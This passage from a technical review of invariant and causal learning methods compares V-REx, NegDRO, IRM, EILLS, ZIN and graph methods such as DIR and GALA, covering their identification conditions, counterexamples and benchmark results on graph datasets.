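The only property of the variance that the repaired proof uses is that it is never negative, so the proof also works with $\lambda=0$. This holds even if the model sees the whole graph. Under a true $do(S=s)$, the non-causal part is the same for every graph and carries no information about the label, so no function of $C$ and $S$ has a lower risk than $f_Y$. Minimising the mean risk over true interventions is therefore enough for identification, and the variance penalty can at most help with training on limited data. In V-REx, by contrast, the environments may all favour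 the shortcut, as on Colored MNIST, where only the penalty can make the objective favour the causal predictor instead.

The theorem assumes that only one candidate exists and compares functions of that candidate, so it doesn't show that DIR will find $C$. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that several subsets may reach the same objective in practice. If the roof alone were enough to recognise a house, the roof and the whole house would both be valid rationales. Wu and colleagues would prefer the smallest candidate, by Occam's razor, but DIR uses a preset size. The theorem also doesn't cover the exchange of complements under a wrong split, which is not an intervention on $S$.

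### Adding noise to the features

The theorems on V-REx use do-interventions, but in many experiments it is more realistic to disturb a feature while its causes continue to act on it. For example, a drug might raise the level of a protein while everything else that regulates the protein still affects it. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective*, analyse such *additive interventions* in linear models and show that two environments can be enough for any number of features.

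In the example with $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, an additive intervention could increase the variance of a noise term. If the three variances are $\sigma_X^2$, $\sigma_Y^2$ and $\sigma_Z^2$, the risk is

$$R=(1-a-b)^2\sigma_X^2+(1-b)^2\sigma_Y^2+b^2\sigma_Z^2 .$$

Which predictors have equal risk depends on which variances differ between the two environments. In the table, every variance that does not change is 1.

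| Difference between the environments | Predictors with equal risk | Lowest risk among them |
|---|---|---|
| $\sigma_Z^2$ | $b=0$ | (1, 0), risk 1 |
| $\sigma_X^2$ | $a+b=1$ | (0.5, 0.5), risk 0.5 |
| $\sigma_Y^2$ | $b=1$ | (0, 1), risk 1 |
| $\sigma_X^2$ and $\sigma_Z^2$ both rise from 1 to 2 | (1, 0) only | (1, 0), risk 1 |
| $\sigma_X^2$ is 2 in the first environment, $\sigma_Z^2$ is 2 in the second | $a=1$ or $a=1-2b$ | (1, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.25), risk 0.75 |

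Krueger and colleagues work out the first and third cases. In the third, requiring equal risk selects a model that predicts the label entirely from its effect. Wang and colleagues exclude this case in their method, NegDRO, by assuming that the label's noise has the same variance in every environment.

In the fourth row, the difference between the two risks is $(1-a-b)^2+b^2$, a sum of squares that is zero only for the causal predictor. The fifth row also changes both variances, but in opposite directions, so the difference is $(1-a-b)^2-b^2$, which is zero for many other predictors as well.

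### The condition for uniqueness

The same reasoning works with $p$ features. Let $\delta_e$ be the vector of disturbances that environment $e$ adds to the features, and let $\Delta_e=\mathbb{E}[\delta_e\delta_e^\top]$, whose diagonal contains the average squared disturbance of each feature. For a predictor with coefficients $\beta$, the risk has the form

$$R_e(\beta)=Q(\beta)+v^\top\Delta_e v,$$

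where $Q$ is the same in every environment and $v$ is an invertible linear function of the difference between $\beta$ and the causal coefficients. In the example, $v=(1-a-b,\,-b)$. If two environments have equal risk, $v^\top(\Delta_1-\Delta_2)v=0$. If $\Delta_1-\Delta_2$ is positive definite, meaning that $v^\top(\Delta_1-\Delta_2)v$ is positive for every $v$ except zero, then $v$ must be zero and the predictor must be causal.

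Wang and colleagues need only a weaker version of this condition, in which some weighted average of the $\Delta_e$ over one group of environments exceeds some weighted average over another group by a positive definite matrix. Nobody has to know the groups or the weights. In their example, the diagonal entries are (3, 3, 0), (0, 0, 3) and (1, 1, 1). No single environment has stronger disturbances than another in every direction, but the average of the first two is (1.5, 1.5, 1.5), which exceeds the third.

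Three environments with entries (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) do not meet the condition. Equal risk then requires only $v_1^2=v_2^2=v_3^2$, which many predictors satisfy. Adding an environment with no disturbances would meet the condition, because equal risk would then require all three squares to be zero.

If each environment disturbs at most one feature, the condition is both necessary and sufficient for the causal predictor to be the only one with equal risk across environments. Wang and colleagues call the condition "nearly" necessary because they prove necessity only in this case.

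Two environments are enough only if the disturbances vary in every direction. Suppose the second environment adds 1 to both $N_X$ and $N_Z$ for every example. Both features change, but the difference in risk between the environments is the single square $(1-a-2b)^2$, so the predictor (1/3, 1/3) has a risk of 2/3 in both. Independent random disturbances of the two features would rule out this predictor.

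Hidden confounding does no harm here, because an unobserved variable that influences both the features and the label affects $Q$ but not $\Delta_e$, so its effect cancels when we compare risks. In the previous section's example with a hidden common cause, the difference between the two risks at coefficient $\beta$ is $2(1-\beta)^2$, which is zero only at the causal coefficient, $\beta = 1$.

Researchers may be unable to disturb every feature, and then many predictors have equal risk across interventions. Wang and colleagues prove that disturbing only the direct effects of the label is still enough to find the causal predictor, if one chooses the predictor with the lowest risk among these. The first row of the table is an example, with noise added to $Z$ alone. The result requires that there is no hidden confounding and that the disturbances of the direct effects are uncorrelated with those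 of the other features.

### Why gradient descent finds the causal model

NegDRO (negative-weight distributionally robust optimisation) uses the MM-REx objective with squared loss, where each of the $m$ weights can go as low as $-\alpha$. Negative weights make the objective nonconvex, and gradient descent on a nonconvex function can end at a poor solution, as it did with $do(Z=0)$. Wang and colleagues prove that this cannot happen with NegDRO if their condition holds and $\alpha$ is large.

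Dividing the objective by $1+m\alpha$ doesn't change its solutions, but it makes the weights add up to $1/(1+m\alpha)$, so everything the environments share almost disappears when $\alpha$ is large. The remainder is mostly the terms $v^\top\Delta_ev$. These grow with the square of the distance along any straight line away from the causal coefficients, and the condition guarantees that their worst-case combination is positive. The objective therefore slopes upwards in every direction from the causal model and has no flat spot far from it. A do-intervention lacks this property because it also removes a feature's dependence on its causes, so the terms that are linear in the coefficients no longer cancel.

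For a finite $\alpha$, the distance between NegDRO's solution and the causal coefficients is at most proportional to $1/(1+m\alpha)$. In the fourth row of the table, the weight on $Z$ is exactly $1/(3+\alpha)$, or 0.043 at $\alpha=20$. V-REx approaches the causal model more slowly in the same two environments. The gap between the risks is quadratic in the weight $b$ on $Z$, so its square is of fourth order, and $b$ solves $\lambda b^3+5b=2$. At $\lambda=1000$, $b$ is still 0.11. Once $\lambda$ is large, halving $b$ requires about eight times the penalty, whereas halving the weight in NegDRO requires roughly twice the $\alpha$.

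With finite data, the guarantee is weak by statistical standards. The bound on the error shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it requires sixteen times as much data. In simulations with up to 20,000 examples per environment, the error fell at about this rate. Wang and colleagues leave open whether an efficient algorithm could reach the usual square-root rate. If some features are never disturbed, their bound shrinks only with the eighth root.

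Simulations compared NegDRO with other methods on data from four environments, with 5,000 examples in each and between 5 and 120 features. Two features were direct causes of the label and two were effects. The environments disturbed only the first five features, and all the others were irrelevant to the label. With $\alpha=20$ throughout, NegDRO's estimates stayed close to the causal coefficients for every number of features.

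Causal Dantzig and DRIG, two methods that compare the gradients of the risks, did well with 5 features but failed with more, because they require disturbances of every feature. EILLS (environment invariant linear least squares) was more accurate than NegDRO with up to 20 features, but exceeded the 30-minute time limit with 25 or more. Invariant causal prediction exceeded the limit with only 20.

A second simulation had two environments with 10,000 examples each and strong noise on the label's only direct effect. Wang and colleagues varied the noise on the other three features. NegDRO approached the causal coefficients whether this noise was absent, weak or strong, but the two gradient methods did so only when it was strong. Wang and colleagues gave the competing methods, except EILLS, the settings that came closest to the true coefficients, so the comparison did not favour NegDRO in that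 respect. However, all the data came from linear models with additive interventions, the case NegDRO was designed for.

### How many environments other methods need

With $m$ environments, equal risk imposes $m-1$ equations on the $p$ coefficients, so isolated solutions would normally require about $p+1$ environments. NegDRO can work with two because a single equation fixes all the coefficients if it sets a sum of $p$ independent squares to zero.

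The practical version of IRM requires that rescaling the model's output cannot reduce the risk in any environment. For linear models with squared loss, this gives one equation per environment, $\mathbb{E}_e[\hat Y(Y-\hat Y)]=0$. In the example with the observational data and $do(Z=0)$, only the predictors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2/3) satisfy both equations. The causal predictor has the lowest mean risk of the three, so IRM selects it, whereas requiring exactly equal risks left a tie.

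According to Wang and colleagues, the original IRM theory requires at least as many environments as features. Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026), in *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-Environment Data*, write that IRM does not generally guarantee recovery of the direct causes, even in linear models, and cite a 2021 critique by Kamath and colleagues. They also note that the practical version of IRM can be sensitive to its starting point and settings.

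EILLS is stricter and penalises any correlation between the prediction error and each feature with a nonzero coefficient, separately in each environment. The spurious predictor (1, 2/3) fails this test in the observational data, where its error correlates with $X$. EILLS requires no particular kind of intervention, but it assumes that there is no hidden confounding and that any set of features containing a non-cause fails the test in some environment. The second assumption is hard to check in advance and gives an experimenter little guidance on which features to disturb, whereas the condition for NegDRO refers directly to the disturbances.

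Zhang and colleagues call a set of features invariant if the least-squares regression of the label on them has the same coefficients and the same risk in every environment. The spurious predictor (1, 2/3) does not qualify, because the regression on $X$ and $Z$ gives coefficients (0.5, 0.5) in the observational data. Requiring the coefficients to match also detects changes that tests on the residuals can miss. Their main model excludes hidden confounding, as EILLS does, but allows any intervention on the features.

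The first procedure looks for the set of features with the best combination of low risk and invariance. The second is for data that don't determine all the causes. For each feature, it searches for the most invariant set that omits the feature. If even this set clearly violates invariance, the feature belongs to every invariant set and must be a cause.

In the example, two sets are invariant across the observational data and $do(Z=0)$: $\{X\}$ and the empty set, which is invariant because the label has the same distribution in both environments. The first procedure would choose $\{X\}$, since its risk is 1 and the empty set's is 2. The second would not name any cause, since the empty set omits $X$. Adding a third environment where $X$ has a larger variance would change the label's variance and rule out the empty set.

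| Method | What must match | Environments needed | How it searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-REx, Theorem 1 | Risks | Three do-interventions per feature | Gradient descent, without a guarantee |
| NegDRO | Risks | At least two, with the required difference in disturbances | Gradient descent, with a guarantee |
| IRM | The best classifier on the representation | At least as many as features, according to Wang and colleagues | Gradient descent, without a guarantee |
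| EILLS | Zero correlation between errors and selected features | Enough to expose every set that contains a non-cause | All subsets |
| Zhang and colleagues | Regression coefficients and risks | Enough variation, from any kind of intervention on the features | Subsets, with pruning |

### The cost of searching subsets

With 25 features there are about 34 million subsets, and each further feature doubles the number. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) uses NP-hardness to examine whether a better algorithm could avoid this growth. An algorithm that solved every instance of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time would imply P = NP, meaning that any problem whose solutions are quick to check would also be quick to solve. Most computer scientists doubt this. Sparse regression, which looks for a small set of useful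 features, can also be NP-hard.

Such a barrier concerns the worst case and does not contradict NegDRO's guarantee, which holds only for linear models whose environments meet its condition. Zhang and colleagues instead write the search as a mixed-integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1, here marking whether each feature is included. A branch-and-bound algorithm then divides the subsets into groups, computes a limit on how good any subset in a group could be, and discards the groups that cannot beat the best subset found so far. This can still take exponential time, but if it is stopped early, the algorithm reports how far the current answer could be from the optimum.

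### When an invariant set is not worst-case optimal

The direct causes may not be the best set of features for prediction. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) studies this question when people react to a predictor. In one example, an insurer predicts the probability of a claim from a car's colour and its number of safety features, and customers can change either to get a lower premium. Adding safety features reduces both the predicted and the actual probability of a claim, while changing the colour may reduce only the predicted probability.

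A predictor based on the direct causes protects the insurer from the second kind of change, but it also ignores any effects of the label that customers cannot manipulate, even though these may be informative.

Kühne and colleagues therefore use the *stable blanket*. It excludes all direct effects of the label that someone could manipulate, and everything downstream of those effects, then keeps the remaining features that carry information about the label. The distribution of the label given these features is the same under every allowed intervention. In the example with $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, if people can change $X$ but not $Z$, the stable blanket contains both features, and the best predictor from it is again $(0.5,0.5)$.

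For two common classes of objectives, Kühne and colleagues prove that the stable blanket is never worse than the direct causes. Under any fixed intervention, it is also the best choice among predictors that avoid the excluded features. They give conditions under which it has the lowest worst-case risk of all predictors, and use counterexamples to show that this result can fail without them.

The excluded features can be useful when one manipulable effect partly explains another feature. Suppose that people can change $Z$ in any way they like, but that a further feature

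$$W=Y+Z+N_W$$

always follows this equation, with independent noise of variance 1. The stable blanket excludes $Z$ because people can manipulate it, and $W$ because it is downstream of $Z$. Only $X$ remains, with a risk of 1. Yet $W-Z$ equals $Y+N_W$ whatever people do to $Z$, so the predictor

$$\hat Y=\tfrac12\,(X+W-Z)$$

has an error of $\tfrac12(N_Y-N_W)$ and a risk of 0.5 under every such intervention. Liu and colleagues' counterexample, described earlier, has the same causal structure between the label and the two other variables.

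This predictor has equal risk in every training environment and a lower mean risk than the causal one, so a variance penalty favours it at any $\lambda$. It does so even though the label's distribution given $X$, $Z$ and $W$ changes with each new mechanism for $Z$. To exclude this predictor, the training environments would also have to include interventions on $W$, as Theorem 1 requires. If nobody can intervene on $W$ after training, excluding the predictor would double the squared error without improving prediction.

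## Interventions built from a learned split of the input

The theorems on DIR assume that the true division of the input into $C$ and $S$ is known, but it is unknown during training. Wu and colleagues instead compute the interventional risks from the model's own rationale $\tilde C$ and complement $\tilde S$, then use these risks to update how the model selects them. The method is therefore circular, because swapping complements intervenes on the non-causal part only if the model has already found the causal part, and the interventions are meant to help it do so.

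Wu and colleagues aim to minimise the risk subject to the label being independent of $\tilde S$ given $\tilde C$. The exchange cannot be used to check this constraint. In the recombined data, every complement is paired with every rationale and its label, so the complement is independent of both under any split, including one that takes the base as the rationale instead of the motif.

### Two-piece graphs

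Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, study the problem in a very simple model. The label is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Each graph joins a causal piece (here called the motif) and a spurious piece (the base), and each piece has a $+1$ version and a $-1$ version. The motif differs from the label with probability $\alpha$ in every environment, while the base differs from it with a probability $\beta_e$ that depends on the environment. Given the label, the two mismatches are independent, so the pair $(\alpha,\beta_e)$ describes an environment completely.

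The environments (0.25, 0.1) and (0.25, 0.2) have the same error rates as the two training environments of Colored MNIST, with the motif in place of shape and the base in place of colour. Pooling them in equal parts gives (0.25, 0.15) and hides the variation in the base's error rate.

Suppose the model mistakes the base for the causal part, and the data contain 100 graphs with label $+1$ and 100 with label $-1$. Of the graphs labelled $+1$, 85 have the $+1$ base. The exchange joins each of these bases to the motifs of all 200 graphs. Of those motifs, $75+25=100$ are the $+1$ version, so the motif now agrees with the label half the time. The recombined data are (0.5, 0.15), so the exchange has erased the true signal and kept the shortcut. With the correct split, the same procedure gives (0.25, 0.5) and erases the shortcut.

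The interventional variance does not reveal the mistake. A model that predicts from the base has a risk of 0.15 with every complement, so the variance is zero. A model that correctly selects the motif also has zero variance, but its risk is 0.25. The penalised objective is therefore lower for the wrong split at every $\lambda$. For a model that selects the base in a fraction $q$ of the graphs and the motif in the rest, the objective is

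$$J_\lambda = 0.25-0.10\,q .$$

V-REx with the true environments would add $0.0025\,\lambda q^2$, the only term that works against the shortcut.

The same is true of any split. After the exchange, the complement carries no information about the label, so the best predictor does not use it and has equal risk for every complement. The objective then ranks splits only by how well the rationale predicts the label in the pooled data, as ERM would with the same edge selector. DIR's multiplication of logits does not prevent this. For two classes with rationale logits $(t,-t)$ and complement logits $(u,-u)$, the joint logits differ by $t\,[\sigma(u)+\sigma(-u)]=t$ for every complement.

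Whether this ranking is harmful depends on where the label's noise comes from. $S$ cannot predict the label better than $C$ in the fully informative model, which Wu and colleagues assume, but it can in the partially informative model, as Halder, Dissanayake and Dutta (2025) show in *Learning Invariant Graph Representations Through Redundant Information*. Two-piece graphs belong to the partially informative model whenever $\alpha$ is above zero. Under DIR's assumptions, its objective has the right minimum. ERM with the same selector has it too, so the interventions can at most help training reach it.

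### Two worlds with the same data

Splitting the graphs more carefully would not solve the problem in general. In the table below, the motif is causal in World A and the base is causal in World B.

| | Motif disagrees with label | Base disagrees with label |
|---|---|---|
| World A, environment 1 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| World A, environment 2 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| World B, environment 1 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| World B, environment 2 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
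| Either world, pooled | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The pooled data are the same in both worlds in every respect, not only in these two averages. Both pieces match the label in $0.75\times0.85=63.75\%$ of the graphs, only the base in 21.25%, only the motif in 11.25%, and neither in 3.75%. In each world, one of the two rates is constant, so the errors stay independent after pooling.

The impossibility follows because a learning method that receives only the pooled data receives the same distribution in both worlds, so it selects the same piece in both. The motif is the wrong choice in World B, and the base is the wrong choice in World A. A method that chooses at random does no better, because its chances of being right in the two worlds add up to at most 1. More pooled data cannot help, but environment labels would, since the motif's error rate is constant across environments only in World A.

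These numbers come from Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, who proved the result for features in general before Chen and colleagues carried it over to graphs. Their theorem uses the fact that one can write any distribution of two features $A$ and $B$ and a label as

$$P(A,B,Y)=P(B)\,P(Y\mid B)\,P(A\mid Y,B).$$

Each factor can come from a suitable function of earlier variables and random noise. Whatever the real process was, the same data could therefore have come from one in which $B$ causes the label and $A$ is a by-product.

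Lin and colleagues also tested this with images. World A is ordinary Colored MNIST. For World B they made a variant, MCOLOR, in which colour determines the label, apart from 15% noise, and the digit's shape is spurious. In both test sets the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time. ERM relied mostly on colour in both worlds, and its accuracy was 14.5% on Colored MNIST and 80.1% on MCOLOR. IRM, which was given the true environments, reached 66.4% and 84.7%.

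*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) introduces EIIL, which trains an ordinary model, uses it to divide the data into environments, and then looks for features that are invariant across them. EIIL got 67.2% on Colored MNIST, slightly more than IRM, but only 17.8% on MCOLOR. Its success on Colored MNIST depended on the first model having learned the spurious feature. On MCOLOR, the first model learned the causal feature, and EIIL discarded it.

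### Variation sufficiency and variation consistency

Chen and colleagues respond with two conditions on the training environments. One, *variation sufficiency*, requires that every spurious subgraph's relation to the label differ between at least two environments, while the causal subgraph's relation stays the same. This rules out environments such as (0.25, 0.15) and (0.25, 0.15), where the base is as stable as the motif and even a method given environment labels could not tell them apart. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) gives a related condition for data with many spurious directions: some difference between environments must expose every one of them. If a base's colour changed between environments but its size did not, for example, a method could eliminate the colour but not the size.

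*Variation consistency* concerns the relative strength of the two correlations. Chen and colleagues formally require $H(C\mid Y)\neq H(S\mid Y)$ in every training environment, where the entropy $H$ measures how uncertain the part remains when the label is known. For error rates below one half, this means $\alpha\neq\beta_e$. Their explanation is stricter, since it also requires the same part to have the stronger correlation in all environments. They want to exclude pairs of environments such as (0.2, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3), which satisfy the inequality but pool to (0.2, 0.2). In the pooled data, one could exchange the roles of motif and base without changing anything.

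Chen and colleagues write that the second condition resolves Lin and colleagues' counterexample, but the table of the two worlds contradicts this, even under the stricter reading. The spurious piece has the stronger correlation in both environments of World A, and the causal piece does in both environments of World B. Each world satisfies both conditions, yet the pooled data are identical. The conditions require one piece to be consistently stronger but don't specify which, so a method that works under them must get that information from somewhere else.

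### Auxiliary information

Lin and colleagues get it from an additional variable $Z$, such as the time or place at which someone recorded each example. Suppose that half of the two-piece graphs date from one year, when the environment was (0.25, 0.1), and half from the next, when it was (0.25, 0.2). The date then recovers the environments. Their method, ZIN, does not need to know in advance which dates belong together. It learns a function $\rho(Z)$ that assigns each example to $K$ environments, possibly in fractions, and adds the penalty

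$$\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[R_k(f)-R_k(f_k)\big]$$

to the average loss. Here $f$ is the shared predictor and $f_k$ is a predictor that uses the same features but fits environment $k$ alone. The penalty is large if the features relate to the label differently in different environments. ZIN chooses $\rho$ to make it as large as possible, and the features to make the total loss as small as possible.

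Given some further assumptions, such as that every feature carries some information of its own about the label, ZIN finds the causal features if and only if two conditions hold. First, once the causal features are known, no grouping based on $Z$ may give further information about the label. Second, for each spurious feature, some grouping based on $Z$ must change that feature's relation to the label. A direct cause or effect of the label is therefore unsuitable as $Z$. The label itself, or the input and label together, are also unsuitable because they allow groupings that make even the causal features appear unstable.

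In a simulation with time as $Z$, ZIN's lowest accuracy over four test environments was 85.4%, compared with 57.3% for ERM, 16.8% for EIIL and 85.5% for IRM with the true environments. In a test on photographs of faces, the task was to detect smiling and the shortcut was gender. Lin and colleagues gave ZIN other attributes, such as age and glasses, but not gender. With one attribute, its worst-case accuracy was 47.6%, the same as ERM's. With seven, it was 67.3%, still below the 75.0% that IRM achieved when given gender. On satellite data, ZIN did better with location (66.1%) than with climate (62.5%), and ERM scored 58.3%. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference between location and climate to the first condition, since climate directly helps to predict land cover type.

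Chen and colleagues object that such information is often unavailable or expensive for graphs, and that nobody can verify the requirements on $Z$ without further assumptions. The second objection also applies to their own conditions, which refer to environments and subgraphs that the method does not observe. But a researcher who knows how the data arose can at least argue for the requirements on $Z$, for instance that the date of a measurement does not affect a molecule's properties.

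### Grouping graphs by an assistant's mistakes

Chen and colleagues' own method, GALA (graph invariant learning assistant), first trains an ordinary model as an "assistant". It then splits the training graphs into those the assistant classifies correctly and those it gets wrong. In World A, an assistant that predicts the label from the base classifies 85% of the graphs correctly. In the notation of two-piece graphs, the two groups are (0.25, 0) and (0.25, 1). The motif has the same relation to the label in both groups, but the base's relation is reversed.

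The main model learns to select a subgraph and to classify from it. An additional contrastive loss makes the representations of two graphs more similar if they have the same label but different predictions from the assistant, and less similar if they have different labels but the same prediction. In World A, pairs of the first kind always have different bases, but their motifs match in $0.75^2+0.25^2=62.5\%$ of cases. Pairs of the second kind always have the same base, but their motifs match in only 37.5% of cases. Selecting the motif is therefore better than selecting the base for both parts of the loss. Unlike an exchange of complements, this procedure does not start from the main model's own split, so it can correct a model that has selected the base.

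In World B, the same steps would again select the motif, even though the base is now the cause. They divide the graphs by whether the assistant is right, which depends on the label, and this makes the base appear unstable. Lin and colleagues' objection to grouping by the input and the label together therefore applies here too.

Besides the two conditions, GALA's theorem assumes that the causal subgraphs all have a known size, and that the spurious subgraphs in the two groups share no information once the label is known. The assumption about spurious subgraphs concerns the true spurious part, so one can't check it without already having the right split. *Pruning Spurious Subgraphs for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) points to another assumption, that graphs with the same label have similar causal subgraphs. This may fail if several unrelated chemical groups can make a molecule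 toxic.

Chen and colleagues argue that GALA also works when the causal correlation is the stronger one. They say the assistant then learns both pieces and the two groups exchange roles, which makes no difference because the objective treats the groups symmetrically. They measured the groups in their experiments and report that the causal piece kept its relation to the label in both cases. But an assistant that had learned only the causal piece would produce groups in which that piece is always right or always wrong. The argument therefore requires the assistant to rely on the shortcut too, which the pooled data do not guarantee.

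### The two-piece experiments

Chen and colleagues ran their experiments on a version with three classes and 9,000 training graphs. A causal strength of 0.7 means that the motif follows the label with probability 0.7 and is otherwise chosen at random from the three types. The random choice can also match the label, so an accuracy of about 80% is possible. They set the spurious strength to 0.33 in the test data to remove the bias. The table below gives test accuracies in per cent, averaged over five runs, with the two training strengths in the column headings.

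| Method | Causal 0.8, spurious 0.6 | Causal 0.8, spurious 0.7 | Causal 0.8, spurious 0.9 | Causal 0.7, spurious 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.3 | 75.7 | 51.4 | 42.7 |
| V-REx | 77.7 | 75.0 | 49.5 | 41.7 |
| ERM with a subgraph selector | 83.8 | 83.1 | 53.4 | 38.3 |
| GREA | 82.9 | 82.7 | 50.3 | 39.0 |
| CIGA | 84.0 | 83.2 | 57.9 | 43.6 |
| GALA | 84.3 | 83.7 | 76.4 | 72.5 |
| Oracle | 84.7 | 85.4 | 84.3 | 78.4 |

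GREA, which recombines rationales and complements from different graphs, does better than ERM when the causal piece is stronger than the shortcut and slightly worse when the shortcut is much stronger. The recombining does not seem to cause the improvement, because a model with a subgraph selector and ordinary ERM training gets almost the same results as GREA in all four columns. This is what one would expect if recombining leaves the ranking of splits unchanged.

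CIGA, from the earlier paper that described the fully and partially informative models, also uses a contrastive loss, but draws its pairs from all graphs with the same label. It favours whichever piece varies less within a class, which is the base when the shortcut is stronger. GALA mainly differs in using the assistant to help choose the pairs, which raises the accuracy in the last column from 43.6% to 72.5%.

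The V-REx figures are weak evidence about V-REx itself. Because the environments were supposed to be unknown, Chen and colleagues split the training data into two random halves. Every predictor has the same expected risk in both halves, so the penalty measures only sampling noise. *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) proposes checking constructed environments by measuring how much information the input gives about the environment, and requires at least 0.05 nats (about 0.07 bits). Random halves would fail this check, but so would the true environments of Colored MNIST, where shape and colour together give only about 0.001 nats of information about an image's environment. The variance penalty still has an effect there, because the environments differ in how colour relates to the label. A better check would therefore use the label as well as the input.

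Chen and colleagues left DIR out of the comparison because they regard GREA as a more sophisticated variant of it. They did implement DIR for a separate study, with a causal strength of 0.7 and spurious strengths between 0.5 and 0.7. They report that methods that generate or infer environments lost much of their accuracy in that study, or even fell below ERM, when the stronger correlation was not the one the method needed to be stronger.

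GALA's result also depended on more than the pooled training data. Chen and colleagues chose each method's settings using validation data in which the spurious strength was 0.2 lower than in training, though never below one third. For the last column, it was 0.9 in training and 0.7 in validation. The validation set was in effect a second environment, and could be used to distinguish World A from World B. It was used to tune all the methods, but Chen and colleagues had more settings to choose from for GALA, including seven penalty weights and several kinds of assistant, while they ran GREA with a single penalty weight.

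Halder and colleagues repeated the experiment two years later. With strengths of 0.7 and 0.9, GALA reached 64.4%, 8 points lower than in the original paper but far above ERM (42.1%) and GREA (39.5%). Their own method, RIG, reached 65.6%. It keeps GALA's assistant and adds a term that rewards label information shared by the rationale and the complement, so that a predictive shortcut can remain in the complement. Both methods had standard deviations of more than 4 points, so the difference between them could easily be chance.

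### Assuming that the shortcut is larger

In *Empowering Graph Invariance Learning with Deep Spurious Infomax*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2024) criticise existing methods for assuming that the shortcut has a particular strength. They argue that methods that generate or infer environments typically need a weak shortcut, while a method called DisC needs a strong one. Their own method, EQuAD, instead assumes that the spurious part is larger than the causal part. In a molecule, for example, a small functional group often determines the property of interest, while the scaffold makes up most of the graph.

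EQuAD first trains a network without labels, so that its representation of the whole graph shares as much information as possible with the representations of the individual nodes. Yao and colleagues prove that this representation contains only spurious features if the spurious part of the graph is large enough and each node mainly encodes the part it belongs to. On the motif graphs of Wu and colleagues, a classifier using this representation had a test accuracy below 40%, not far above the one third expected from guessing. EQuAD then trains a second network to predict the label from features unrelated to the first network's.

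Size can separate the two worlds because it does not depend on how either piece relates to the label. If the base is the larger piece, EQuAD treats it as spurious, which is right in World A and wrong in World B. A chemist may be able to tell whether this assumption holds for a particular property, but it cannot be checked from the pooled data.

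## Results on graph data

### DIR on four datasets

Wu and colleagues tested DIR on one artificial and three real datasets. Spurious-Motif consists of the motif graphs described earlier. Its bias is the share of training graphs in which the motif is attached to the base it is most often paired with, and a balanced version has no such correlation. The test set pairs motifs with bases at random, but it also uses much larger bases, which raises the average graph size from 25 nodes to 89. MNIST-75sp turns images of handwritten digits into graphs of up to 75 patches, with random noise added to the test graphs. Graph-SST2 contains sentences with positive or negative sentiment, and the words are linked more densely in some sentences than in others, with the density differing between training and test data. The task in Molhiv is to predict whether a molecule inhibits HIV replication, and the dataset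 has no deliberate shift.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, except for Molhiv, where it gives ROC-AUC, also in per cent. ROC-AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random active molecule above a random inactive one, so guessing scores 50.

| Method | Balanced | Bias 0.5 | Bias 0.7 | Bias 0.9 | Digits (MNIST-75sp) | Sentences (Graph-SST2) | Molecules (Molhiv) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
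| ERM | 43.0 | 39.7 | 38.9 | 33.6 | 12.7 | 81.4 | 76.2 |
| V-REx, random groups | 42.8 | 39.4 | 39.1 | 34.8 | 18.9 | 81.8 | 75.6 |
| DIR with $\lambda=0$ | 45.9 | 43.8 | 42.7 | 37.1 | 17.7 | 81.7 | 76.1 |
| DIR | 47.0 | 45.5 | 43.4 | 39.9 | 20.4 | 83.3 | 77.1 |

DIR has the highest score in every column, even when compared with seven other methods that the table omits. At a bias of 0.9, ERM does no better than guessing among three classes, and DIR scores 6.3 points higher.

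The scores on Spurious-Motif are low even without a shortcut. In the balanced version, the base is independent of the label, yet ERM classifies only 43.0% of graphs correctly and DIR 47.0%. Most of the errors must therefore have another cause, probably the larger test graphs.

DIR also finds few of the right edges. On average, 26% of the five edges it scores highest belong to the motif in the balanced data, and 19% at a bias of 0.9. The best competing method reached 22% and 15%. These figures make it hard to attribute DIR's accuracy to finding the causal part.

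### Separating the variance term from the rest

Comparing the row with $\lambda=0$ to full DIR isolates the effect of the variance penalty. The $\lambda=0$ version still selects a rationale, exchanges complements and multiplies the logits, but it minimises only the mean risk. The next table divides DIR's advantage over ERM into two parts. Its last row combines the standard errors that Wu and colleagues report for the two versions of DIR.

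| Points gained | Balanced | Bias 0.5 | Bias 0.7 | Bias 0.9 | Digits (MNIST-75sp) | Sentences (Graph-SST2) | Molecules (Molhiv) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection and exchange | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Variance term | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Standard error of the variance term's gain | 3.6 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

On Spurious-Motif, the variance term adds 1.6 points on average and the rest of the method adds 3.6. On Graph-SST2 and Molhiv, the method's advantage is smaller, and nearly all of it comes from the variance term. The gain from the variance term is always less than twice its standard error, but it is positive in all seven columns, which would happen by chance once in 128 times if the columns were independent. The full version also had one more setting to tune, which by itself favours it slightly.

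The values of $\lambda$ listed earlier, from 0.0001 for MNIST-75sp to 100 for Graph-SST2, raise further doubts. With ten classes, the cross-entropy loss starts near 2.3. If $\lambda$ stayed at 0.0001 throughout, even a risk variance of 1 would add only 0.0001 to it, so the 2.6-point gain on MNIST-75sp is probably noise. The evidence for Graph-SST2 is better, because the penalty was strong and the gain is 1.5 standard errors. Wu and colleagues also report that accuracy drops sharply on every dataset if $\lambda$ is too large.

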